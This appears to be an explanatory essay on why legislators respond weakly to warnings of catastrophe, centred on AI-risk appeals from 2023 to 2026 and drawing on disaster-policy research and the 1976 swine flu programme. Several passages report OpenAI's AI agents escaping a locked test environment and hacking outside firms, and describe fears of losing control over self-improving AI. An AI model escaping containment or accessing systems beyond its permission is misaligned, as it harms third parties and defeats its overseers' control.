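# How legislators respond to warnings of catastrophe, and how the framing of appeals affects them

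## The warnings, the requests and the steps from hearing to acting

Scientists, officials and campaigners often warn legislators about catastrophic risks, which are possible events that would kill or ruin very many people, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or the failure of a financial system. The extreme case is extinction risk, which some writers call existential risk. Since 2023 many of these warnings have been about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the most insistent have come from the companies that build it. Legislators often do little in response. People disagree about why, and about whether different wording or a different request would lead legislators to do more.

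A roundtable in Washington on 16 April 2026 illustrated many of the difficulties in getting legislators to act on warnings about AI. A subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee invited AI executives, academics and policy specialists to discuss "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". According to the news report *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether any of the panelists believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, said he did not think AI was going to kill them, then asked for serious federal funding of AI safety research. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored AI's implications for national security. Other members worried about chatbots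 handling government data, fake pornography and energy use, while Eric Burlison of Missouri asked how districts could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, took the danger seriously but doubted that Congress would act on it, saying "I don't have faith in this institution."

### The public warnings, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, made the first of the large public appeals in March 2023. Its open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The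 letter also asked for auditing, liability rules and public money for safety research, but the call for a pause largely overshadowed these requests.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a single 22-word sentence calling on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It drew signatures from people who had stayed away from the March letter, including the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The trade-off for this broader support was that the sentence proposed no policy.

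In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) reproduced the statement, which opened with the health and prosperity that AI tools might bring, then turned to the companies whose stated goal is superintelligence. The signatories wanted a prohibition on developing it until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. They were an odd coalition that included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign.

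The next appeal came from inside the companies, a week after OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside firms. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and said that developers might have to pace their work. On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that companies close to automating AI research might lose the ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept any one of them from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An early version had 1,171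 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the count had reached 1,324 when the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August.

Amodei went beyond that request on 12 September. Progress had sped up sharply since the summer, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The July incident had also persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned with human aims, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

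1. Companies give outside evaluators, working inside the firm, access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

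He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated 30 November, gave legislators the most detailed guidance of these appeals. It named five principles, which *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) or began using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or bodies they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or even a training run. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.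 A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, possibly by requiring a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The fifth principle was to moderate the rate of progress across the industry. Amodei wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), so that states could go further. He also wanted to keep companies' existing liability for harm, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced that passage with approval. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

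Washington moved far more slowly. Two days after the September essay, Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found the chief executives apparently aligned and the legislators divided. House Speaker Mike Johnson talked of a "partnership" with the companies, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that Senate talks would let the industry police itself. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press report, described the warnings as running into political intransigence. At the end of September, the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. By early December, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, noted that no new laws had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. This is weak evidence that the appeal failed, because Congress seldom passes major legislation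 in eleven weeks, and this period included a midterm election.

Legislators also have some reason to discount a warning from a company that might profit from the remedy. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules with fixed costs that large companies can afford and startups cannot. But this objection to the plan doesn't bear on whether the danger is real.

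### Five kinds of request

Advocates call what they specifically want from a legislator "the ask", such as a signature on a statement, support for a bill or funding for a programme. Most of the public warnings gave legislators little to do. The March 2023 signatories addressed laboratories first and governments only as a fallback. The May 2023 sentence contained no ask. The October 2025 coalition wanted a prohibition but did not say who should enact it, and the July 2026 employees addressed "the U.S. government" without mentioning Congress. A member of Congress could have agreed with all four and still had no bill to vote for, so the lack of legislation afterwards does not amount to a refusal.

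Advocates who speak to legislators directly tend to be more specific. In November 2023, Bourgon (2023), chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, gave a written statement to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". He told the senators that building such systems before solving the safety problem would most likely lead to human extinction. In about two pages, he made almost the full range of possible requests, from an international coalition that would refuse to build smarter-than-human AI to a bigger budget for a federal standards agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, later developed the coalition idea into a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances while still letting people use current,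 safe AI.

| Kind of request | What the legislature would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halt some or all development of more capable AI for a limited time | The six-month moratorium of March 2023, if laboratories refused to stop |
| Ban | Forbid a defined kind of system, with no fixed end date | The October 2025 prohibition; the treaty of Scher and colleagues |
| Binding rules | Set conditions for developing or releasing AI, and enforce them | Licences for frontier developers (Bourgon); compulsory testing and a power to block models (Amodei) |
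| Disclosure | Make companies report what they find or what goes wrong | Reports of serious incidents (Amodei) |
| Money | Pay for safety research, testing and expert staff | Federal research on tests for dangerous capabilities (Bourgon) |

These categories overlap somewhat. The October 2025 ban has conditions for lifting it, so an optimist could regard it as a long pause. The July 2026 request for "tools" fits best under money, although the tools are meant to make a slowdown possible. Disclosure can also backfire without a binding rule. Bourgon pointed out that requiring companies to report their safety tests, but not to run any, gives them a reason not to test.

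### From attention to money

Uptake is how far an appeal gets with a legislator. It has six steps:

- attention: the member reads the briefing or turns up to the meeting;
- belief: the member thinks the danger is real;
- a public position: the member speaks, signs or endorses;
- a vote;
- a law;
- money to carry the law out.

Success at one step is poor evidence of success at the next. Burlison gave AI his attention at the April roundtable, but he was interested in investment. Frost believed the warnings and had made a public statement, but he still expected Congress to fail. Belief also doesn't determine which request a legislator will support. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired a hearing in July 2023 at which Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified. He acknowledged the experts' warnings of extinction and proposed licensing and independent testing, but predicted that a pause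 would not happen.

After a legislature passes a bill, a veto or a lack of funding can still stop it from taking effect as intended. California's legislature passed a safety bill for large AI models in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation the incoming Democratic Congress enacted, though another academic in the same article thought some Republicans might now cooperate. A law that is enacted may still lack money for enforcement, because Congress usually creates programmes and funds them through separate bills. One of Bourgon's requests was for more money to enforce existing export controls on computer chips.

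A better-worded email can win many more meetings but few additional supporters for a bill. To use invented numbers, suppose it doubles the share of House offices that agree to a meeting, from 10 to 20 per cent. With 435 members, that is about 44 extra meetings. If one meeting in ten produces a co-sponsor, the bill gains about four, while a majority takes 218. If the committee chair declines to schedule the bill, it will probably never reach a vote.

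Legislators can also skip steps. Believing in extinction risk is not enough to make them act, and they can support some requests without believing in it. Atkinson did not believe that AI would kill everyone but still wanted the government to fund safety research because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work". A member of Congress could vote for that funding for the same reason, or to keep ahead of China.

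### Framing, salience and random assignment

Framing is the choice of how to present something, and researchers distinguish two forms. An equivalence frame puts the same facts in different words. If a disease threatens 600 people, an official can describe a programme as saving 200 of them or as letting 400 die. The two descriptions are logically identical, so if people respond differently, the wording must be the cause. An emphasis frame stresses one side of an issue, as when one advocate talks about AI and jobs and another about AI and extinction. The two advocates present different facts, so a legislator who responds to one and ignores the other may be reacting sensibly to the difference in information.

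Much of the argument about how to "frame" AI risk concerns neither of these, because the request changes along with the wording. A pause and a licensing scheme are different policies, and a legislator who prefers the second is not necessarily responding to how it was framed. Press coverage of the July 2026 letter shows how easily different requests get confused. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a request for help building the means to slow AI down should that ever become necessary. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story carried by ABC7, reported instead that staff had urged the government to slow development so that safety could catch up. A congressional aide who saw only the second account would have briefed the member on a request that nobody had made. The description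 of Amodei's waiting period comes closer to a true equivalence frame. VandeHei and Allen called it a "60- to 90-day pause", which fairly describes the same delay but uses a word that Amodei had made a point of rejecting.

Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to others, as distinct from which side they take on it. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports an October 2025 poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. That figure measures their position but not how many would change their vote over the issue, which a legislator facing re-election would want to know.

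It is hard to tell from events alone whether a message worked. If Congress passes an AI safety law in 2027, the law will have followed Amodei's essays, the July hacking incident and a change of party control in both chambers, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Random assignment can isolate the effect of a message, at least on the early steps of uptake. A researcher randomly assigns some legislators to receive a message about jobs and others to receive one about extinction. On average the two groups will be alike in party, district and prior interest, and both will live through the same news, so any difference in their responses beyond what chance would produce comes from the message. A field experiment does this through real contacts with real legislators, while a survey experiment randomly assigns different versions of a questionnaire.

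Legislatures are small, so chance can still produce a sizeable gap between groups. If each group has 100 offices, and 20 reply to one message and 30 to the other, the gap is 10 percentage points. Its standard error (how much the gap would typically vary by chance) is √(0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 6 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to +22 points, so the second message might be much better at drawing replies or no better. Researchers also cannot randomly assign a federal law to half of a Congress, so most of the evidence on votes, statutes and budgets has to come from history and from comparing cases.

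## Why a legislator who believes a warning may still not act

A legislator who accepts that a danger is real still has to spend time, money and political capital on preventing it. Political scientists have proposed that many do not because of what voters reward, how crowded the agenda is, or how many people can block a bill. Better-worded warnings would help with only some of these obstacles. There is also a respectable argument that doing nothing is sometimes the right decision. Researchers have tested the claims about voters with election returns and experiments, but most of the claims about institutions rest on case studies and formal reasoning.

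### Votes for relief, none for preparation

The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters in the United States. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined county results from the presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with federal spending records and estimates of disaster damage. They sorted the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and planning for earthquakes. They tested whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more of either in the three years before an election. Their model compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national conditions in each election year, the damage the county had suffered and its vote four years earlier.

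Spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness had no measurable benefit. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out a benefit close to that of relief. Presidents and Congresses behaved as if they knew this. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

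Healy and Malhotra estimated that preparedness spending prevents losses worth many times its cost. A 1 per cent increase in spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.105 per cent less damage in the next. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of preparedness prevented about $49.4 million of losses, a return of more than $7 per dollar within a single cycle. They put the total return at about $15 per dollar after including later years and allowing for interest and for the wearing out of levees and equipment. That figure is an average over past projects, and the next project would probably return less because governments tend to fund the most urgent ones first, but a return well below $15 would still justify spending more.

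Voters may ignore this bargain partly because preparedness spending rarely reaches them as direct payments. They rewarded disaster relief when it was paid to individuals, but not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to test whether voters would reward such payments. The data did not support other explanations. If voters were crediting the wrong president for slow projects, they should have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term, and they did not. If they had short memories, spending in the final year should have counted for more than earlier spending, but it had a similar effect. Voters also rewarded large projects no more than small ones.

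These results concern presidents. Healy and Malhotra's estimates for Senate elections were too imprecise to support a conclusion. Administrations also did not assign relief money at random. They sent more to counties that already supported them, and the statistical model adjusts for this, but perhaps imperfectly. The word "myopic" may also be unfair to voters. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) sets out a model in which perfectly rational voters react to disasters outside an incumbent's control, because a disaster gives them new information about the incumbent. Voters learn much more from how a government copes with a flood than from a levee in a dry year.

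### A disaster with a 1 per cent yearly chance

Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of striking each year and would do $100 billion of damage. A $1 billion programme would halve that damage. The chance that the disaster strikes at least once in a four-year term is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent, so the expected saving within the term is about 0.039 × $50 billion, or $2 billion, twice the programme's cost. Over twenty years the expected saving is about $10 billion before discounting.

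A legislator who votes for this programme has about a 96 per cent chance of ending the term with $1 billion spent and no disaster. For a member of the US House, who faces voters every two years, the chance is 98 per cent. A legislator would need to stay in office for 69 years to have an even chance of seeing the programme used. If the disaster does come, voters will see $50 billion of destruction but not the other $50 billion that the programme prevented. An opponent who voted against the programme will usually have the same disaster-free record and less spending to defend.

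This problem was mild in the counties Healy and Malhotra studied. In 95 per cent of the county-election periods, at least one event did $50,000 or more of damage, so voters had regular chances to see whether preparation worked. They get far fewer chances with pandemics or AI catastrophes. Extinction is the extreme case, because it would leave no relief effort to reward and no voters to compare outcomes.

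If this account is right, advocates should give legislators visible results to point to before any disaster occurs, such as a testing centre in the district, a yearly count of dangerous faults that inspectors found, or protection against smaller harms that happen often. The evidence that visible preparation wins votes is thin but encouraging. In the late 1990s, through a programme called Project Impact, the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and worked directly with local leaders and businesses. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democratic presidential vote changed 1.9 per cent more favourably in participating counties than elsewhere. However, the agency chose the communities, so they may have differed in other ways.

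### Whether voters really object to prevention

Healy and Malhotra used election results to infer what voters wanted. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people directly, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in a 2023 follow-up. In the first survey, 69 per cent of respondents chose prevention and 20 per cent chose relief when they had to pick a priority. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Respondents favoured prevention by almost the same margin whether they had read arguments for both sides or only one.

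The researchers also described imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or on relief, and others had declined to. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. To compare this with real votes, Gilens and colleagues looked up state ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of the 11 that legislatures had put on a general-election ballot, against 75 per cent of legislative referendums generally. The sample is small, and supporters probably timed some of the votes to follow a disaster.

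Both sets of results can be true. Respondents knew exactly what each imaginary governor had spent, while real voters watch relief efforts on the news and rarely hear about levees. Gilens and colleagues think voters may fail to reward preparedness because they lack information, not because they are indifferent. People do not seem to get that information from living through a disaster. *Preparation versus relief* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2021) describes research by Bechtel and Mannino, who found that a lack of experience with disasters did not explain opposition to preparedness.

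Legislators may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public, and the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises their findings. Voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief. Legislators typically assumed that the public cared more about relief, and were more willing to fund it. This mistake could keep prevention budgets low even if voters would reward higher ones.

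This suggests a cheap remedy, which is to show legislators what their constituents think and help them publicize what they have done. It is hard to guess how much this would help. An imaginary governor with one known decision is much easier to judge than a real one with hundreds, so the 3.3 ratio is better evidence of which kind of spending people prefer than of how many votes prevention would win.

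### Why voters might punish the politician who prepares

Informed and rational voters could still leave a legislator worse off for acting. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a formal model of elections in which politicians know their own motives and voters do not. The voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention. They re-elect them at very high rates anyway, and they would punish an incumbent who spent more. These three results look contradictory, but a simplified example with invented numbers shows how they can fit together:

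1. Voters believe that one politician in four is self-serving and would use a large prevention programme to steer contracts to friends. The other three are honest.
2. Half of the self-serving politicians would launch such a programme. Only 10 per cent of the honest ones would, because they gain nothing from it personally and have other priorities.
3. Out of 1,000 politicians, 125 self-serving ones and 75 honest ones launch programmes. A voter who sees a large programme should therefore conclude that its sponsor is self-serving with a probability of 125/200, or 62.5 per cent.
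4. An unknown challenger is self-serving with a probability of only 25 per cent, so the voter does better to replace the sponsor.
5. Of the 800 politicians who launch nothing, 125 are self-serving, or about 16 per cent. The voter does better to keep them than to gamble on a challenger, even while wishing they would spend more.
6. Honest politicians who want to stay in office notice this and hold back. If only 2 per cent of them still launch programmes, the probability that a sponsor is self-serving rises to about 89 per cent.

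Voters in the example want prevention, but they cannot tell whether a politician is protecting them or enriching friends. This can happen even when nobody is stupid or short-sighted. David Sacks voiced a similar suspicion, about a company rather than a legislator, when he charged that Amodei's plan amounts to regulatory capture.

A model can show that this pattern is possible, but not that real voters reason this way. *Who Do You Trust?* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2023) tested one part of the mechanism in a laboratory game. Players acting as citizens could contribute real money to prevent a simulated disaster. A player acting as leader knew the true cost and reported it to them, but could exaggerate. The researchers varied whether leaders could profit when citizens paid too much. When leaders could profit, citizens trusted them less and contributed less.

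The survey evidence that distrust matters is weaker. Gilens and colleagues offered respondents the risk of corruption as a reason to prefer relief, and respondents did not find it especially persuasive. Distrust may matter more when people have to hand over money to a particular leader than when they answer a question about government in general. If distrust does matter, legislators need ways to prove that they cannot profit from the programme. In UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, Andrews suggested committing the funds to specific uses in advance and using taxes that raise no net revenue.

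### Impatience and distrust

Distrust can also look like impatience. Someone who values next year's benefits 3 per cent less than this year's, purely because they come later, would value a $100 benefit at about $86 if it arrived in five years and $30 if it arrived in forty. Someone who is perfectly patient but thinks there is a 3 per cent chance each year that the government will break its promise would arrive at the same values. Both people would give a pollster the same answers about a long-term policy.

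Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, described an experiment that separated the two explanations. They asked Americans about a reform to Social Security, the federal pension programme, that would raise taxes modestly and trim benefits now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. Respondents were randomly assigned to read that the crisis would otherwise come in five years or in forty. Support was nearly 20 per cent higher among those who read that it would come in five.

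Telling some respondents that the reform would be "easy to carry out" shrank this gap significantly, which should not have happened if impatience had caused the gap. Timing mattered only to people who had little trust in government. Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that respondents placed a low value on the future or worried that they would not live to see it. In an early draft, *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), they reported that timing and trust mattered most when the survey encouraged people to think about the policy's short-term cost to themselves.

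The evidence on reassurance is stronger than the evidence on trust, because the researchers could randomly assign only reassurance. People who trust the government may differ from others in ways that also affect how they regard the future. Social Security is also an unusually familiar programme with known beneficiaries, so the findings may not fully apply to AI or to countries with different political habits.

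A more frightening description of the danger will not help if the main problem is that voters doubt the promised protection will arrive. Jacobs and Matthews recommended simple policies and money that the law reserves for one purpose. In follow-up studies, Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes when a trust fund would hold the revenue, and more willing to pay fuel taxes for infrastructure when their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project. An AI safety agency funded by a dedicated fee might therefore win more support than a general promise to fund research each year.

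### Scarce attention and sudden events

A legislator who believes a warning may still not act on it because it never reaches the agenda. A legislature can hold only so many hearings and floor votes, and its members can follow only a few subjects closely. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued that these limits make policy change uneven. A few specialists handle most issues for years while policy barely changes. Occasionally, many legislators turn to an issue at once, and policy changes more in a few months than it had in the previous decade.

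John Kingdon, another political scientist, described in 1984 how such a break can happen. He pictured three streams that mostly flow separately: the problems officials are paying attention to, the policy proposals specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. A law becomes likely when the three come together, which Kingdon called an open policy window. Windows close quickly, so he stressed the role of people who keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has caught officials' attention.

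In January 2005 experts were describing flood protection in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but little happened. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The following year, as Healy and Malhotra recount, Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control with 64 per cent of the vote. The measure won easily even in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly protect. The engineers' case was much the same as before, but voters had now seen the damage a levee failure could cause.

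Katrina was what Kingdon and others call a focusing event. Thomas Birkland defined such events as sudden, uncommon and harmful. The harm is concentrated on a place or group, and the public and officials learn of the event at about the same time. He found that some kinds of disaster changed policy much more than others, partly because only some fields had an organised group of experts with proposals ready. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 meets much of Birkland's definition, although the damage was less visible to the public than the damage from a flood.

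Long-term dangers seldom produce focusing events until it is too late, as Jacobs and Matthews pointed out in their 2008 draft. Even when one occurs, its effect wears off. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed somewhat, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it. Federal work on the city's levees after Hurricane Betsy in 1965 was supposed to finish in 1978 but was still incomplete when Katrina arrived. Routine disasters do not seem to help much either. Across all counties, Healy and Malhotra found no significant link between recent damage and preparedness spending.

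Legislators also take cues from one another about what deserves attention. *Bottom Up?* uses more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021 to trace how the topics that state legislators posted about followed those of other groups. The legislators responded consistently to debates among members of Congress, strongly to the public in their own states, and moderately to regional media. This is evidence only about attention, since a legislator can post about a subject without forming a view on it. An unmeasured news story could also have prompted all of these groups at once.

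The agenda theories imply that an advocate's timing matters more than their phrasing. A group with a drafted bill, a sponsor and a cost estimate can use a window that lasts a few months, while a group that starts drafting after the disaster will probably miss it. These theories are weaker at predicting future successes than at explaining past ones, because almost any law has some event before it and nobody can say in advance which event will be enough.

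### Organised opponents, vetoes and other countries

Suppose a bill reaches the agenda. It would cost five companies $200 million each and give each of 330 million people a benefit worth $10. The benefits total $3.3 billion and the costs $1 billion, so the bill is a clear net gain. But each company has reason to spend millions fighting it, and hardly anyone will write to their legislator over $10. Economists call this the problem of concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. The problem is worse for bills that prevent disasters, because the people who would otherwise have died do not know who they are and so cannot organise.

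Lobbyists can influence what legislators work on without changing their minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) models lobbying as a gift of policy information, political intelligence and labour to carefully chosen legislators, usually ones who already agree with the lobbyist. A busy member who is sympathetic to two causes will get further on the one that comes with research and draft amendments. This could explain why a legislator who believes in a catastrophic risk works on other issues instead. It also suggests that safety groups should offer staff time and expertise to legislators who already believe the warning, instead of repeating it.

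AI differs from the usual case because some of the companies that would bear the costs of rules are asking for them. If Sacks is right about regulatory capture, the rules would also bring those companies a concentrated benefit. The industry has lobbied both for and against rules, and its spending is best discussed with the legislative record since 2023.

Opponents also need to block a bill at only one of the stages it must pass, which political scientists call veto points. A federal bill in the United States normally has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, usually with 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and then past the president. If a bill had to pass five veto points and had a 70 per cent chance at each, independently of the others, its overall chance would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The real chances are not independent, since a popular bill tends to do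 well at every stage, but a bill that is likely to pass each stage can still be likely to fail overall.

Members may also prefer to let someone else decide. Foster (2021) argued in *Three Essays on Executive Action* that gridlock cannot fully explain why Congress fails to legislate when members expect the president to act alone. Members may willingly give up authority to avoid attacks from voters or interest groups. If so, an advocate gets further by making inaction as visible and as risky as action, for example by forcing a recorded vote. Institutions do leave room for choice. Jacobs (2016) noted in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* that democratic governments vary substantially in how willing they are to invest in the long term.

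When the danger is global, most of the benefit of prevention goes to people who cannot vote for the legislator. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population. If it spent $10 billion on a programme that brought $100 billion of expected benefits spread evenly over humanity, Americans would receive only $4 billion. Each country would therefore like the others to pay, which is the free-rider problem. But the problem eases as the expected benefits grow. If they were $1 trillion worldwide, Americans alone would receive $40 billion, which could justify the whole cost.

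A legislator may also hesitate to restrict AI because acting alone might not reduce the danger. If one country slows its companies down and a rival continues, the danger may be nearly as great as before, and the first country will have lost ground. The natural answer is a conditional commitment, such as a limit that takes effect only once other countries have adopted it and inspectors can verify their compliance. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty intended to provide one. Without such an agreement, legislators can still support measures that benefit their own country whatever rivals do, such as better security for the most capable models.

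### When waiting is reasonable

Sometimes the legislator has good reason to wait, although the explanations so far have assumed that he or she ought to act. Warnings are common, some past ones proved false, and acting on a false one wastes money and makes people less likely to listen to the next. Strict limits on AI could also delay medicines and other benefits.

Experts on AI also disagree with one another. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academic researchers. About 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks from advanced AI, while 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, and many legislators probably hold both too. Field found that respondents broadly divided between seeing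 AI as a controllable tool and seeing it as an uncontrollable agent.

Only about 10 per cent of the people Field emailed answered the survey, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme. The 42 per cent who thought that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about answered before the rapid advances of 2026. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Field took this as a reason to explain those ideas better, but people who find the danger implausible may not bother to read about it.

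Disagreement over a warning makes waiting attractive if time will show whether the warning is true. Suppose legislators think it has a 10 per cent chance of being true. Prevention would cost $10 billion and work completely, while a disaster would cost $200 billion. Never acting has an expected cost of $20 billion, so acting now is better than never acting. But suppose a year of research would establish for certain whether the danger is real, and a real danger has a 5 per cent chance of striking during that year. Ignoring the price of the research, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (0.05 × $200 billion + 0.95 × $10 billion), or about $2 billion. This is far less than the $10 billion cost of acting at once, because there is a 90 per cent chance that prevention is unnecessary.

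With these numbers, waiting remains the better choice unless the chance of a real danger striking within the year exceeds about 47 per cent. But if the disaster would cost $20 trillion, the threshold falls to about 0.45 per cent. The case for waiting is therefore strong for moderate dangers and weak for extreme ones, unless legislators are very confident that the disaster is not imminent. Waiting also makes sense only if the research will give a clear answer and prevention will still work afterwards. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* questioned whether prevention would still work when they warned of losing control over automated AI research. Amodei's judgements that a pause made little sense in 2023 and that limits were due by 2026 also depend on when waiting stops being worthwhile.

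Legislators who are waiting for good reasons should respond more to evidence than to rhetoric. They should also be more willing to support requests that have little downside if the warning is false, especially those that help establish whether it is true, such as safety research, independent testing and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. The risk is that each study ends with a call for another. A legislature can guard against this by specifying in the law which test result would trigger stricter rules, so that members decide what would convince them before they see the results.

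## Past warnings of catastrophe and what legislatures did

In the half-century before the AI warnings, scientists and officials warned Congress about flu pandemics, engineered microbes, asteroids, the loss of the ozone layer and a warming climate. Congress voted the full sum requested within three weeks in one case, but passed no comparable law for 34 years in another.

### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 flu broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of them, one of whom had died. Scientists blamed a similar virus for the pandemic of 1918, which had killed about half a million Americans, and they expected nobody under 50 to have specific antibodies. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an account that a later health secretary commissioned, describes what followed. On 24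 March President Gerald Ford gathered leading scientists at the White House, asked for a show of hands on mass vaccination and heard no objection. The same day he asked Congress for $135 million, about 60 cents per American. Both chambers had approved the funding by 12 April, and Ford signed the bill on 15 April.

The officials sounded more certain in public than they were in private. Experts had told Ford that a pandemic was possible but nobody knew how likely. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, generally refused to give a probability, though he once offered "one to 99". He then told congressional committees there was a "strong possibility" of swine flu the following season. One expert who had raised his hand at the White House later wished he had told Ford to wait for evidence of a real threat.

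Vaccine makers threatened to stop production unless the government protected them from lawsuits, and Congress hesitated. On 1 August newspapers reported a severe lung disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Investigators ruled out swine flu within days, and the illness, now called Legionnaires' disease, turned out to be bacterial. The outbreak still apparently served as a focusing event, and Congress passed the liability law, which Ford signed on 12 August.

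The swine flu pandemic feared in 1976 never came, but about 45 million people were vaccinated against it between 1 October and 16 December that year, according to a draft review by the federal health department, *Lessons Learned from 1976 Swine Influenza Program*. Officials then stopped the programme because vaccinated people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disorder, at a higher rate than unvaccinated people. Doctors had reported 532 cases and 32 deaths by then, though the vaccine may not have caused all of them.

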